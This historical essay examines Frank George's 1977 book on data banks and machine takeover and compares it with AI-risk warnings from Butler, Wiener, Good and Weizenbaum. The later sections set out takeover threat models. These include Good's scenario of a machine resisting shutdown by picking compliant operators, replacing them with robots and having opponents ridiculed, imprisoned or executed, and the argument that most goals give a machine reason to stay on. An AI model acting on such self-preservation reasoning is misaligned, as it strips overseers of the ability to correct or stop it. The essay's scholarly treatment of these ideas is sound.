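# Frank George's "Machine Takeover" (1977) and its place in the history of AI risk thought

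## Frank George and the setting of his 1977 book

*Machine Takeover: The Growing Threat to Human Freedom in a Computer-Controlled Society* is a 1977 book by Frank George (1921–1997), then professor of cybernetics at Brunel University in west London. According to Will (1978), who reviewed the book for *American Scientist*, George warned of two dangers. Data banks, which were large computer stores of records, especially about people, could be used for blackmail. He also thought artificial intelligence would lead to totalitarian rule if it took over. George had spent nearly twenty years urging industry, schools and government to adopt computers before he published this warning.

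### Cybernetics, and where George put artificial intelligence

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organisations. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named it in his 1948 book *Cybernetics*, from the Greek word for a helmsman. Its central idea is feedback. A helmsman compares the ship's heading with the course he wants, turns the rudder to reduce the difference, and checks the heading again. A thermostat uses the same loop, and Wiener thought the nervous system does too when a hand reaches for a pencil. The promise of cybernetics was that, if the loop is the same in all these cases, one body of mathematics should describe them all.

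Asaro recounts in *An historical essay on cybernetics* that early cyberneticians worked mainly on two questions: how best to design systems that depend on both a person and a machine, and how far a computer resembles a brain. To answer the second, they looked for the feedback mechanisms behind mental life and tried to build computers that simulated them. Cognitive science and artificial intelligence both grew out of that work.

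Even so, AI and cybernetics separated early. After a meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956, the people who wanted to understand the brain and the people who wanted to write useful programs had little to do with each other. AI researchers mostly wrote programs for digital computers to prove theorems or play games, and many of them did not much care whether a brain did it the same way. Cyberneticians continued to treat brains, factories and governments as the same kind of system.

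George never accepted the split between AI and cybernetics. Elstob (1998), a colleague who had worked with him since about 1970, recalls in the memoir *Frank George* that he felt AI was part of cybernetics and should not be separated from it. His teaching and writing reflected this view. In the second edition of *The Brain as a Computer*, his best-known book, AI is one topic among many, alongside automata, learning theory, neurology and perception. The *Syllabus of taught course for research students* at Brunel University began with artificial systems, natural systems and applied cybernetics side by side.

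George probably covered both data banks and thinking machines in the 1977 book partly because he thought of a machine, a mind and a society as the same kind of control system.

### From Wiener's book to the Brunel institute

George came to Cambridge late, after war service in the RAF as a fighter pilot and then an instructor. He took a double first in mathematics and moral sciences, the university's old name for philosophy and its neighbours. While he was there he read Wiener's *Cybernetics*, which had just come out. Elstob remembered him describing the extraordinary excitement of it, and thought that the book changed his life. The loyalty lasted. Nearly half a century later, in a short tribute, George (1994), in *For Norbert Wiener*, predicted that people would remember Wiener above all for a science that had joined the physical and the behavioural sciences. (Wiener also gave warnings of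 his own about automation.)

George then spent fifteen years at Bristol University, in a department that combined philosophy and psychology, with periods as a visiting professor at McGill, Princeton and Stanford. He published *The Brain as a Computer* during these years. Elstob dates it to 1962, though the copyright line in the second edition (1973) has 1961. In it George argued that cybernetic models could enrich the understanding of complex human behaviour, when cognitive psychology was just taking shape. Elstob says the book had a great impact.

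Elstob writes that George saw very early what cybernetics could do for industry and government, and wanted to make sure it did. Leonard Hill published George's *Automation, Cybernetics and Society* in London in 1959. *F. H. George. Automation cybernetics and society* (1972), a notice from the Association for Symbolic Logic, lists the book at 283 pages. In 1964 George gave up his university post to run Educational and Scientific Developments, a company that applied cybernetic ideas to training in industry and education.

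In 1968 Tony Benn, the Minister of Technology, backed a national institute of cybernetics, which the cybernetician Stafford Beer had been promoting. Beer was then directing strategy for the International Publishing Corporation, which put up money for the institute. It was set up at Brunel, itself recently founded. George became its head and held a full-time chair, while Gordon Pask, a cybernetician who worked on learning and conversation, held a part-time one. Scott, looking back on the period in The Psychologist, mentions George alongside Pask and Beer. Within a few years the institute had become a full university department that taught only postgraduates. One of its early projects, with money from the government and the computer manufacturer ICL, was a study of how site engineers find faults in computers.

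Not everyone shared the enthusiasm around the founding. In January 1969 the novelist Auberon Waugh made fun of the minister in a Spectator article, *Feedback to Techbinn*. Waugh (1969) quoted Benn's claim that cybernetics "cuts across all others" among the sciences and would deeply touch every aspect of life. Benn had also written that the demand for more information to feed computers would become irresistible. Waugh extrapolated from this to a single gigantic Machine that would hold all the information known to man, draw inferences from it, and take the decisions that control people's lives. He jokingly proposed lying on the census form as a remedy. George later took a similar possibility seriously, that records would accumulate in a machine and authority would move to wherever the records were.

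George himself was still promoting cybernetics in 1970. The jacket text of his *Cybernetics in Management*, published that year and reproduced on the web page *Books*, describes a straightforward guide to the methods that cyberneticians used "in modern business and modern Government". It adds that the views of future managers must be "philosophically based and scientifically orientated".

### Whether the doubts began before 1977

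Two other books by George from about 1970 have titles that might suggest second thoughts. For *Computers, Science and Society*, a contemporary review is good evidence that these were slight. The book grew out of eight lectures for a general audience, and Philip Hinchliff reviewed it at length in September 1970 for The Freethinker (1970), a secular humanist weekly. He thought the book well worth reading and its chapter on what computers can do a readable introduction. His main criticism was that George's enthusiasm for science often blinded him to the dangers of the fully automated society that George regarded as virtually inevitable.

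Hinchliff's review supports that reading. According to Hinchliff, George wanted cybernetics to regulate social evolution and end the chaos of the market, and he made a strong case for teaching machines. George also told readers to look to scientists rather than philosophers for guidance on ethical and social questions. Hinchliff objected, following David Hume, that no description of how people behave can establish how they ought to behave. He wished that George knew more philosophy, although George had a first in moral sciences. In Hinchliff's account, George came closest to doubt when he said that society must apply scientific principles to automation if technology is to add to human happiness rather than take away from it.

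It was the reviewer, Hinchliff, who feared that planners with computers would decide what people ought to want, and that bright young men would come to see the machines as real and human beings as abstractions. He closed with a plea not to forget democracy. In his 1977 preface, George similarly traced the threat to people's greed for power and wealth once they can use information processing.

The 1970 book, however, already contained the technical premise. It covered intelligent machines, programs that improve with experience, and the simulation of human organs on a computer. Discussing the chapter on simulation, Hinchliff saw no reason why a computer should not one day simulate most or all of the human nervous system, which would be a giant step towards an artificial brain. To write *Machine Takeover*, George therefore had to change his mind about who would use the machines and for what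 purpose, but not about what they could do.

The argument of *Science and the Crisis in Society* is harder to determine. Wiley-Interscience published the book in 1970, and the library record adds only that it has 168 pages. The title would suit a plea for more science at least as well as a complaint about science, and Hinchliff's review makes the plea seem more likely.

Others near George were uneasy sooner. In November 1970, with Labour out of office, Benn spoke at a workshop on the "Data Bank Society" held by the National Council for Civil Liberties. In the speech, which the Independent reprinted in 1999 as Benn's *Classical Podium*, he called for laws on who may collect information about people, who may store it and pass it on, and for how long. He wanted everyone who entered a fact into such a system to put their name to it, so that an error could be traced to a person. He said he was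 not offering a Luddite answer, but he warned against surrendering power by default to those who hold the information. Benn, who had backed George's institute as a minister, thus made half of George's later case seven years before him, and more hopefully.

By the end of the decade the tone of George's books had changed. The jacket text of *Man the Machine* (1979), also in *Books*, has none of the cheer of 1970. It covers automated factories and huge data banks of private information, then the questions of what happens if the machines fall into the wrong hands or take over by themselves. Jacket text is a publisher's work and proves little about what an author thinks, but the difference is obvious. The reason for the change is uncertain. Elstob writes that George's philosophical training made him wary of treating minds and societies as literally computational, which may be part of it. But Elstob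 describes no change of heart, and the memoir does not mention *Machine Takeover*.

### A warning in a bad decade for British AI

George published at an awkward time to predict intelligent machines. Many British researchers of the 1970s called their field machine intelligence, the name Donald Michie had given his department at Edinburgh. The Science Research Council, which funded much of the work, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion of the field and published his report in 1973 as *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*.

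Lighthill divided the field into three parts. The first was advanced automation, such as machines that read print or control a factory process. The second was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. He saw value in both, though less progress than people had promised. The third was building robots and general problem-solving programs, which was supposed to connect the other two, and he found that it had achieved very little.

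His chief technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program that searches for a solution has to consider sequences of choices, and the number of sequences multiplies with every step. If a game allows 30 moves at each turn, there are 900 sequences of two moves and 729 million of six. A method that works on a toy problem can therefore fail completely on a real one, unless a person supplies the knowledge that cuts the choices down. Michie and the American AI pioneer John McCarthy argued against Lighthill on BBC television that summer, but the council cut its support, and AI research continued at only a few British universities, including Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex. Large-scale public funding returned only in 1983, with the government's Alvey programme.

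The report may have troubled George less than it troubled Michie. Lighthill approved of automation and the study of the brain, which were roughly what cyberneticians had always worked on, and attacked roughly what AI researchers had added. George's department eventually lost its independence, but Elstob attributes this to the university cuts of the early 1980s, when small departments looked uneconomic.

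Lighthill's verdict makes the 1977 book look out of step. Will reports that George thought all the components of an intelligent system already existed in principle and only needed integrating. This was a bold claim four years after Lighthill's official report had found the work of integration to be the weakest part of the field. Will, who worked at IBM's research centre in New York State, thought George was "off base" here and sent readers to other authors for different views.

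### The book and the sources on its contents

Pergamon Press published George's *Machine Takeover* (1977) in Oxford and Elmsford, New York, as part of the Pergamon International Library, a series that ranged from engineering to social studies. The book has 14 preliminary pages and 193 numbered pages, with a two-page list of further reading and indexes of names and subjects. Will gives the American price as $13 in cloth and $6.50 in paper. Elsevier reissued the book as an e-book, *Machine Takeover* (2014), and the page numbers in its contents list show the length of each part.

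George arranged the text in four parts and ten chapters:

| Part | Chapters | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| I. Information and data processing | Quick step from the abacus; Data processing in many worlds | 31 |
| II. Information science | Where the rot sets in; The explosive state; The power game | 59 |
| III. The science of cybernetics | The intelligence factory; Sophisticated monsters | 48 |
| IV. The consequences of modern science | Emotional and aesthetic man; Final rites; The golden road | 47 |

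The chapter titles convey little beyond a mood. "Sophisticated monsters", for example, could head a chapter that raises alarm or one that mocks it. The publisher's description is more useful. According to it, the second part covers the social effects of information science, including the manipulation of people's lives without their knowledge, and the third covers artificial intelligence as part of cybernetics, where George had always said it belonged. If that is right, the longest part of the book is about information and the people who control it, and intelligent machines are a secondary subject.

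Besides the contents list and this description, two sources cover George's argument. The first is an extract from his preface, reproduced in library catalogues, which is the best evidence of what he intended. In it he calls "information pollution" a far greater danger than physical pollution. The second is Will's three-paragraph review, the only independent account of the argument by someone who had read the book. Will was not neutral, since he expected the home computer to make society more democratic and faulted George for "consistent and deep pessimism". His summary agrees with the preface and the publisher's description on data banks and the abuse of information, but the claim that machine rule would end in totalitarianism appears only in his review.

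## How the book says people lose their freedom

George warns that people could lose their freedom in two ways, through data banks and through intelligent machines. Will (1978) thought well of the argument about data banks and poorly of the one about machines.

### From records to blackmail

In Will's summary, George argues that large data banks are too easy to get into and that whoever gets in can blackmail people. Will writes of "real and potential" blackmail, which suggests that George thought some had already happened, but Will gives no example. He says that George had read widely, and he recommends the book, with its many quotations, as an introduction to the subject.

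The databases existed. The Home Office's *Computers* (1975), a 48-page supplement to a government policy paper, summarised how central government, the health service, the police, local government and the nationalised industries used computers.

Computers also made it easier to combine records. When a person's tax file, medical notes and police record are on paper in three buildings, someone has to visit each building to see them all. Once they are on computers, a program can match them by name and date of birth, and can do this for everybody. Hansard (1971), the official record of Parliament, shows an MP raising this point in the Commons. The MP wanted safeguards once the state began to integrate data from various sources, and noted that an official report also mentioned links with the private sector. In the Swedish debate on data banks, one example of what matching could produce was a list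 of divorced, recently retired military specialists with heavy maintenance payments. Such a list would be very useful to a hostile power, even if none of the facts in it were secret.

Later events support George on weak security. In November 2007 the Chancellor told Parliament that the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, had lost confidential records of 25 million people, about two in every five in the country. This was a data loss rather than a case of blackmail. EDRi's *New data protection rules asked by UK MPs* (2008) reports that a Commons committee then called for a breach notification law and criminal penalties for those responsible.

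Blackmail is the weakest part of the book's argument. It requires a damaging fact, a victim who will pay to hide it, and someone willing to risk prison. Most records contain no damaging facts. A blackmailer with a data bank could do great harm by choosing the right victims, such as ministers or judges, but it is hard to see how a whole society would lose its freedom this way.

The publisher's description of George's book makes the broader claim that people can use technology to manipulate the lives of others without their knowledge. This differs from blackmail, whose victim knows what is happening. The manipulator also needs no guilty secret, only enough information to predict what will influence each person. Manipulation does not depend on poor security, because the organisation that owns a data bank already has access to it. Better security would protect that organisation's advantage over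 the people recorded there.

George's preface fits this second version better. It describes a society that is changing "without our awareness of what these changes are" and blames the threat on greed for power and wealth, a motive that fits the owners of data banks at least as well as the thieves. This is the stronger argument, and Will barely addresses it. But neither the description nor the preface explains how the manipulation would work, who would do it first, or why the public would fail to notice for long enough to matter.

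Some of George's vocabulary also remains obscure. Will praises him as a keen observer of what he calls the "databank" and "cocktail party" societies, but defines neither term. The meaning of the first is easy enough to guess, because Benn's 1970 workshop had already used the phrase. *The Data Bank Society* (1970), a study of organisations, computers and social freedom, also assessed whether anyone could build integrated data banks covering whole populations. The meaning of "cocktail party" is harder to guess. George may have meant gossip. He was also a psychologist, so he may instead have been alluding to what psychologists called the "cocktail party problem", the question of how a listener follows one voice in a noisy room, which would suit a book about too much information.

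### What Britain did about data banks

The government was already working on the problem when the book came out, though slowly. It had first asked a committee under Kenneth Younger to look at privacy, but only in the private sector. The Home Secretary told the Commons that officials were reviewing the government's own computers separately (Hansard, 1973). Younger's committee concluded that computers in private hands were not at present a threat to privacy but might become one, a conclusion Roy Jenkins later quoted (Hansard, 1976).

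In December 1975 the government published a 13-page White Paper, a statement of the policy it meant to follow. The Home Office's *Computers and privacy* (1975) proposed a permanent agency to oversee computers that held personal information, and a new committee to work out the details. Younger was to chair that committee too, but he died before it began.

Norman Lindop, the director of Hatfield Polytechnic, took his place. The National Archives' *Data Protection Committee* dates the committee's appointment to 22 July 1976 and gives its remit as both the public and private sectors. In March 1977, the year of George's book, an MP asked when legislation would come and was told that it depended on the committee, which had started work only the previous August (Hansard, 1977). Lindop reported in July 1978, but a printing dispute delayed publication until December.

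Ministers described the danger in much milder terms than George did. On the day the report came out, the Home Secretary, Merlyn Rees, told the Commons that the public feared for its privacy because computers could store, retrieve and collate personal information quickly and cheaply. Rees worried that if nobody addressed those fears, people might resist computers, which would hurt efficiency, jobs and prosperity (Hansard, 1978). George saw the computers themselves, in greedy hands, as the problem, while Rees thought public resistance to them was at least as much of a problem.

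Lindop's proposals partly addressed George's concern with power. According to an abstract from NCJRS, an American library of criminal justice research, Lindop wanted an independent Data Protection Authority that would register everyone who used personal data and have powers to investigate. The next government accepted the register but not the authority, William Whitelaw told the Commons (Hansard, 1982). It preferred a single Registrar with a staff of about 20. Parliament passed the Data Protection Act in 1984.

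This history partly supports George's pessimism. The law came seven years after his book and fourteen after Benn's speech, and ministers rejected the strongest part of the plan. Still, officials, MPs and two committees had seen the danger independently of George, and Parliament eventually acted. A public register also answers part of the complaint about manipulation, since people can look up who holds data, but it does much less to limit what a lawful, registered holder can do with that data.

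### From components to totalitarian rule

For the argument about machines there is very little to go on. Will gives it a single sentence. Spelled out, the argument needs four steps:

1. The components of an intelligent system exist, at least in principle.
2. Somebody integrates them, and the result is an intelligent machine.
3. Such machines take over the world.
4. Their rule, or the rule of whoever controls them, is totalitarian.

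Will reports George's support for the first step only. Most of the difficulty lies in the second, because integrating components is rarely simple. Suppose a robot needs five abilities, such as seeing an object, recognising it, planning, moving and checking the result, and each works nine times in ten. If the failures are independent and any one ruins the job, the robot succeeds 0.9⁵ of the time, or about 59%. Engineers can improve this by letting one part correct another, but designing those corrections is a large part of the work.

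Will named recent books by Hubert Dreyfus, Joseph Weizenbaum and Margaret Boden as contrasts to George's views. He did not say which step he rejected, and the three writers disagree, so naming them does not settle it. Dreyfus, a philosopher, argued that human understanding rests on skills and a background that nobody can write down as rules, so the programs of the day could not lead to general intelligence. Boden, who worked on philosophy and psychology at Sussex, was much more sympathetic to AI and thought it could enrich people's picture of themselves. A reader who agreed with Dreyfus would reject the second step, while one who agreed with Boden might accept it and reject the fourth.

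Will was right if he meant that integrating the components of 1977 would not produce intelligent machines, but wrong if he meant that such machines were not coming, since machines now converse in ordinary language and write computer programs. Engineers built them mainly by training very large neural networks on enormous quantities of text. A neural network is a web of simple units, and a computer adjusts the connections between them during training. The same network can do tasks for which researchers used to build separate systems, such as translating and answering questions. A generous reader could still give George some credit for his "in principle", because he knew an ancestor of the method that worked. Neural nets appear among the topics of his *Cybernetics* (1971), as its jacket text on *Books* shows. But the nets of his day were tiny, and nobody had a practical way to train big ones.

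None of the sources contains an argument for the third step. An intelligent machine need not want power, or anything else, and one that did want power would still need a way to get it. In a machine takeover, effective control over society passes from people to machines, either because machines seize it or because people hand it over. Will's summary does not show which George had in mind.

It is also unclear whether the totalitarian rulers would be people using the machines or the machines themselves. If people rule, the two halves of the book fit together. Data banks give a government knowledge of its citizens, intelligent machines do the watching and sorting that once needed thousands of officials, and the greed George describes in his preface is the motive. On this reading, the machines' owners take over rather than the machines themselves. If the machines rule, greed explains the takeover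 only if machines are greedy too.

Even a ruling machine need not be totalitarian. It might run the traffic and the tax system and otherwise leave people alone. Cybernetics offers one possible reason to expect worse. In 1956 the British cybernetician Ross Ashby stated what he called the law of requisite variety. Suppose 12 disturbances can hit a system and its controller has 3 responses. If, for any one response, each disturbance leads to a different result, the controller cannot hold the system to fewer than 12 ÷ 3 = 4 results. To hold it to a single result, the controller needs 12 responses and has to know which disturbance it faces. A controller that aimed to make a whole population behave in one way would therefore need to know a great deal about everyone and have many ways of acting on them, or it would need to reduce the variety by forbidding most of what people do. Both methods sound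 like those of a police state. George would have known this law well, but Will reports no such argument from him. The law also explains only how a machine would have to rule if it aimed for uniformity, not why it would have that aim.

### The later version in *Man the Machine*

George returned to the subject in the paperback *Man the Machine* (Paladin, 1979). Its cover text opens with a quoted claim, presumably George's own, that machines which behave like men "can in the end set up their own machine-controlled society". This describes machine rule more plainly than anything in Will's review or the 1977 preface.

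The rest of the cover text, as *Books* reproduces it, sketches how this might happen. Mechanical drones take over society's chores, and people increasingly entrust the storage and control of information to "electronic brains", which gives machines control of two of the most crucial areas of power. This doesn't require a war, because people hand over the work for convenience.

The cover also describes machines that can sense, perceive, think, reproduce and communicate in a language of their own. Reproduction and language matter to the argument because a society of machines that relied on people to build and repair it, or to pass messages between its members, would not stay independent for long. The cover has separate questions about the wrong hands and about a takeover by the machines, so by 1979 George, or at least his publisher, was distinguishing two dangers that Will's summary of the earlier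 book treats as one.

This argument is better than the one Will reports, but it also has a gap. People who hand over work to the drones could in principle still switch them off, and the cover gives no reason why they could not. One possible reason is that society might come to depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off would cause famine. The cover also doesn't connect its phrase "machines that behave like men" to a motive, though machines that really behaved like men might be as greedy for power as the men in the 1977 preface. It says only that the drones will come "soon, perhaps".

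### The missing microprocessor

Will also complained that the book looked "curiously dated, to contemporary American eyes". It did not mention the microprocessor, a computer's central processor on a single chip, or the home computers the chip had made possible. Will thought these would change society far more profoundly than the data bank, and that a home computer with a terminal could bring about "full, participative democracy if used properly".

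He credited the idea to others without naming them. Ted Nelson had made a well-known case for putting computers in ordinary people's hands in *Computer Lib* (1974). Science for the People's *Book Review* (1978) discussed Nelson's book a few months before Will's review appeared. Will had noticed that George often wrote of "the loss of our dreams", and he ended his review by hoping that George might regain his. He suggested that someone might write a book in five or ten years about how freedom was growing in a computer-based society.

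It is a little unfair to call the book dated. Intel had sold microprocessors since 1971, so a professor of cybernetics could have mentioned them, but the first popular ready-made home computers reached the shops only in 1977. A library record for George's book has a date code of 25 July 1976, three days after Lindop's appointment, which suggests that the publisher already had the book by then. Will was writing in 1978, when the change was already obvious, at least in America.

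Will was right about the scale of the change. Small computers spread to almost every home and then almost every pocket, and they let ordinary people publish and organise in ways that only institutions could in 1977. But full participative democracy did not arrive within ten years, and it has not arrived since.

Will also treated the home computer as a rival to the data bank, but it became the data bank's best source. Once people connected their computers to networks, the machines began to send out data on what their owners read, bought and said, and where they went. In *Presentation for the Miami Book Fair*, the economic historian Skidelsky (2024) compares the result to Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which the governor knows everything about the prisoners and stays invisible to them. Skidelsky argues that people enter this prison voluntarily by using devices for convenience, and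 that companies and governments can then mine the information people give away in the hope of controlling their habits, thoughts and tastes.

Skidelsky's comparison goes too far in some respects. Unlike prisoners, people can vote for privacy laws or leave their phones at home, and *hoping* to control their thoughts is not the same as controlling them. But the comparison works well as a reply to Will, because it describes people being manipulated without their knowledge through the very machines that Will expected to prevent it. The publisher's description lists such manipulation among George's subjects. George allowed for both outcomes in his preface, where he wrote that technological development greatly amplifies the best as well as the worst features of social and economic development. This view is less gloomy than the one Will found in the book as a whole.

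## How George's warning compares with those of Butler, Wiener, Good and Weizenbaum

George's argument, as Will and the cover of *Man the Machine* present it, does not explain why an intelligent machine would take power or why people could not turn it off. Other writers had worked on both questions. Samuel Butler, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good had each described how control might pass from people to machines, as had Joseph Weizenbaum the year before George's book came out. George had admired Wiener since his student days and may have known some of this work. But Will does not say whose writing George quoted, and similarities alone do not show that he drew on these writers.

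### Depending on machines

The oldest of these warnings is Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published on 13 June 1863 in the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler, then a young English sheep farmer and later a famous novelist, applied Charles Darwin's theory of evolution to machinery less than four years after Darwin had published it. He described machines as a new kingdom of life, which had developed from the lever to the engines of the Great Eastern, a giant steamship, much faster than any animal had evolved.

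Butler thought that people select which machines survive, much as nature selects animals, because they keep whichever ones serve them best. He thought, for example, that watches might one day drive clocks to extinction. Engineers also keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and he expected this to do for machines what intellect had done for people. Every machine needs somebody to fuel it, mend it and build its successor, so more and more people spend their lives serving machines. In this account, people keep choosing the more useful machine until they can't do without it, and no machine has to plot to bring this about.

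Butler expected the result to be fairly comfortable. People would be to the machines what horses and dogs are to people, and the machines would treat them kindly because they would depend on humans to breed new machines. He still called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. It is hard to tell how much of this he meant as a joke. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), a professor's treatise has persuaded the people of an imaginary country to destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years. The professor also argues that a society might not be able to turn its machines off, because people would be extinct in six weeks if they lost all their tools, clothes and machine-made food at once.

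The comparison with domestic animals has an obvious weakness. People have bred dogs for usefulness for thousands of years, and the dogs have become more obedient. Selecting machines for human convenience ought to make them more obedient too, unless they become cleverer than the people who select them, as Butler more or less assumed they would.

The drones on the cover of *Man the Machine* follow Butler's route almost exactly, and the unnoticed changes George described in his 1977 preface fit it too. But George's account also includes greedy villains, which Butler's didn't need. Butler's machines are also much kinder than the totalitarian rulers George feared. Their kindness makes the loss of freedom harder to resist, because people kept like well-treated horses have no tyrant to overthrow and little to complain about. George's argument, as Will reports it, doesn't cover this case.

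### Machines with the wrong purpose

Butler did not explain what a machine would try to do with its power. Wiener thought it would do what people had told it to do, and that this might itself be harmful. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) wrote that the catastrophe Butler foresaw was coming nearer as machines became more capable.

Wiener's main example was a program that played checkers, or draughts. The simplest kind of program scores each possible move by adding up factors with fixed weights, such as the number of pieces and their mobility, and plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also stops from time to time to review its past games, and changes the weights to the ones that best match the games it won. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program could beat its programmer, who had chosen the factors but could no longer foresee the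 tactics. Wiener therefore rejected the common view that a machine can produce only what somebody has put into it.

Wiener next argued from cybernetics that a person who supervises a machine is part of a feedback loop, and has to find out what the machine is doing in time to correct it. He compared the failure of this loop to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but he falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are. If a machine is fast enough, the person at the off switch is in the same position, because the switch works but he does not know when to press it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory with a program for maximum output, which could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learned to fight a nuclear war from war games. If the scoring rules of the games differed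 from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules and destroy the country.

Disaster in these cases happens only when a machine has the wrong purpose and acts too fast for people to correct it. If people cannot step in, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that the machine has "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". This is an early statement of what researchers now call alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people actually want.

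Wiener also compared machines to slaves, whose owners want them to be both intelligent and obedient but cannot have both completely. He supposed that many clever Greek slaves had really controlled their Roman masters. This comparison is less convincing than his bottle factory example, because a slave has wishes of his own from the start and Wiener did not show that a machine must have any.

George and Wiener were both cyberneticians, and every cybernetician knew that control depends on information that arrives in time. But the sources on George's book contain nothing like Wiener's bottle factory. George's machines are dangerous only if somebody is greedy or if they "behave like men", as the cover of the 1979 book puts it. In Wiener's example, neither the machine nor the factory owner, who only wants to sell bottles, is greedy. Wiener thought a machine could do great damage simply by being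 faster than the brain, even though he expected the brain to stay better at some level for a long time. His warning therefore did not depend on George's claim that the components of an intelligent system already existed.

George and Wiener were closer on how people might abuse machines. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), published 27 years before George's book, Wiener warned that a person or group might use machines, helpless by themselves, to increase their control over everyone else. The two halves of George's book fit together if we read him as giving roughly the same warning.

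### Why the off switch may fail

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park, gave a reason why machines might suddenly surpass humans. In a 1959 passage quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, he argued that once somebody designs a good enough machine, people can set it to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" follows. Good thought this might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and he wrote of the machines that "the important thing will be to give them the aim of serving human beings."

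Good gave the idea its usual form in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", as quoted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He concluded, in a line that Gizmodo quotes, that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. His paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, adds the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good also wrote there that human survival depended on building one soon.

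A toy calculation, with invented numbers that are not Good's, shows why he chose the word "explosion". Suppose the first machine takes 12 months to design its successor, and each later generation takes two thirds as long as the one before.

| Step | Months for this step | Total months so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 8 | 20 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 25.3 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 28.9 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 31.3 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 35.4 |
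| 20 | 0.005 (about four hours) | 35.99 |

On these assumptions, the total can never exceed 12 ÷ (1 − 2/3) = 36 months, however many generations of machines there are. Half of that time has passed before the third machine is finished.

Several things could prevent this explosion. The fraction might not stay at two thirds. If improvements get harder to find at a rate that exactly cancels the machines' growing skill, every step takes 12 months and the process never speeds up. Each machine must also be built and tested, and if that takes at least one month, no step can be shorter and a hundred generations take more than ten years. The gains might also shrink. If the first successor is 10 points better on some scale, the next 5 and the next 2.5, even endless generations add up to only 20 points. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later treated the whole question as one about the rate of return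 when an intelligence reinvests its abilities in improving itself. Good's argument shows that an explosion is possible, but whether it happens depends on the size of these returns.

By 1970 Good was more worried about control. Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and proposed an association to deal with the dangers. He also took up the suggestion that people could keep such a machine in check by standing ready to cut its power. In the passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* reprints, he explained step by step how this could fail:

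1. The machine recommends who should operate it. It picks well-paid older men who are not afraid of losing their jobs.
2. It replaces these operators with robots.
3. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks".
4. If ridicule is not enough, it has them imprisoned or executed.

Good concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of machines, as they should with politicians. The story assumes that the machine wants to stay on. This is a modest assumption, because a machine with almost any purpose has a reason to stay on so that it can carry out that purpose. If Wiener's bottle factory could understand its own situation, it would resist its owner's attempts to switch it off so that it could keep making bottles.

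George needed this argument because it shows how intelligent machines could lead to a police state and answers the objection that people could simply switch off the drones. The machine in Good's story would also need information about which operators were old, comfortable and unlikely to make trouble, and which opponents were dangerous, and a data bank could supply it. George may have seen this connection between the two halves of his book, but Will did not report it.

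Will's summary doesn't mention an intelligence explosion either, nor does the cover of the 1979 book. The cover mentions machines that reproduce, but machines could reproduce without becoming more intelligent. Without an explosion, the takeover George warned of would presumably be gradual, and people would have longer to notice it and object.

### Decisions that people should keep

Joseph Weizenbaum's doubts began with his own work as a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. He was shocked when people confided in it even though it understood nothing, and more shocked when some psychiatrists thought such programs could treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he made two arguments about handing judgement to machines.

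Weizenbaum's first concern is programs that nobody understands. Many programmers work on a large system over several years, each changing parts that others wrote, and then some of them leave. Eventually no one can explain why the system gives the results it does, but the organisation depends on it and acts on its results. His gravest example was the Vietnam War, in which officers chose which villages to bomb using computers whose inner workings they knew nothing about. In such cases people have lost control without a machine taking it, and nobody can properly answer for what happens.

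His second argument would hold even if every program were perfectly clear. Weizenbaum thought people should never give certain decisions to a computer, even if it could make them. He reported that the AI pioneer John McCarthy had once asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and had answered "nothing". Weizenbaum thought this was the wrong question, because a judge decides as one human being about another, drawing on experience the two partly share, while a computer's intelligence, however great, would be alien to human concerns.

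*The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) traces how AI researchers of the 1970s thought about their responsibility to society. Many of them disliked Weizenbaum's book. Donald Michie, the head of machine intelligence at Edinburgh, called it "demagogy" and believed that reason and technology were, on balance, forces for good. His side can reasonably reply that human judges can be prejudiced and inconsistent, and that if a program gave fairer sentences, a rule against using it would keep some people in prison longer than they deserved. This reply doesn't answer the argument about programs that nobody understands, because nobody can check whether such a program is fair.

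Weizenbaum is also an odd authority for Will to use against George. He rejected George's view that machines would come to think as people do, but he was no less worried about freedom, and he thought people were already losing it to programs that were not intelligent at all. George warned of greedy people and future machines, while Weizenbaum worried about generals and administrators who were willing to let a computer decide, whether or not they were greedy.

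### What AI researchers thought in 1972

Some of these arguments were presented to a group of leading AI researchers five years before George's book. From 11 to 15 June 1972, ten men met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como in Italy to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. According to Powell, Michie organised the meeting with money from the Rockefeller Foundation. He chose papers by Weizenbaum and by Good, his close friend from Bletchley Park, but not Wiener's 1960 article. McCarthy attended, but George did not. Nine of the ten came from computing or the industries around it, and the tenth was a director of the Bank of Scotland whom Michie invited as a layman. The director of the villa thought the group badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

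One of the ten was Peter Will of IBM, almost certainly the Peter M. Will who reviewed George's book. The reviewer also worked at IBM. Powell reports that Michie described the man at the villa as an expert on industrial robots, and a P. M. Will had published research in 1971 on how robots can measure distances optically.

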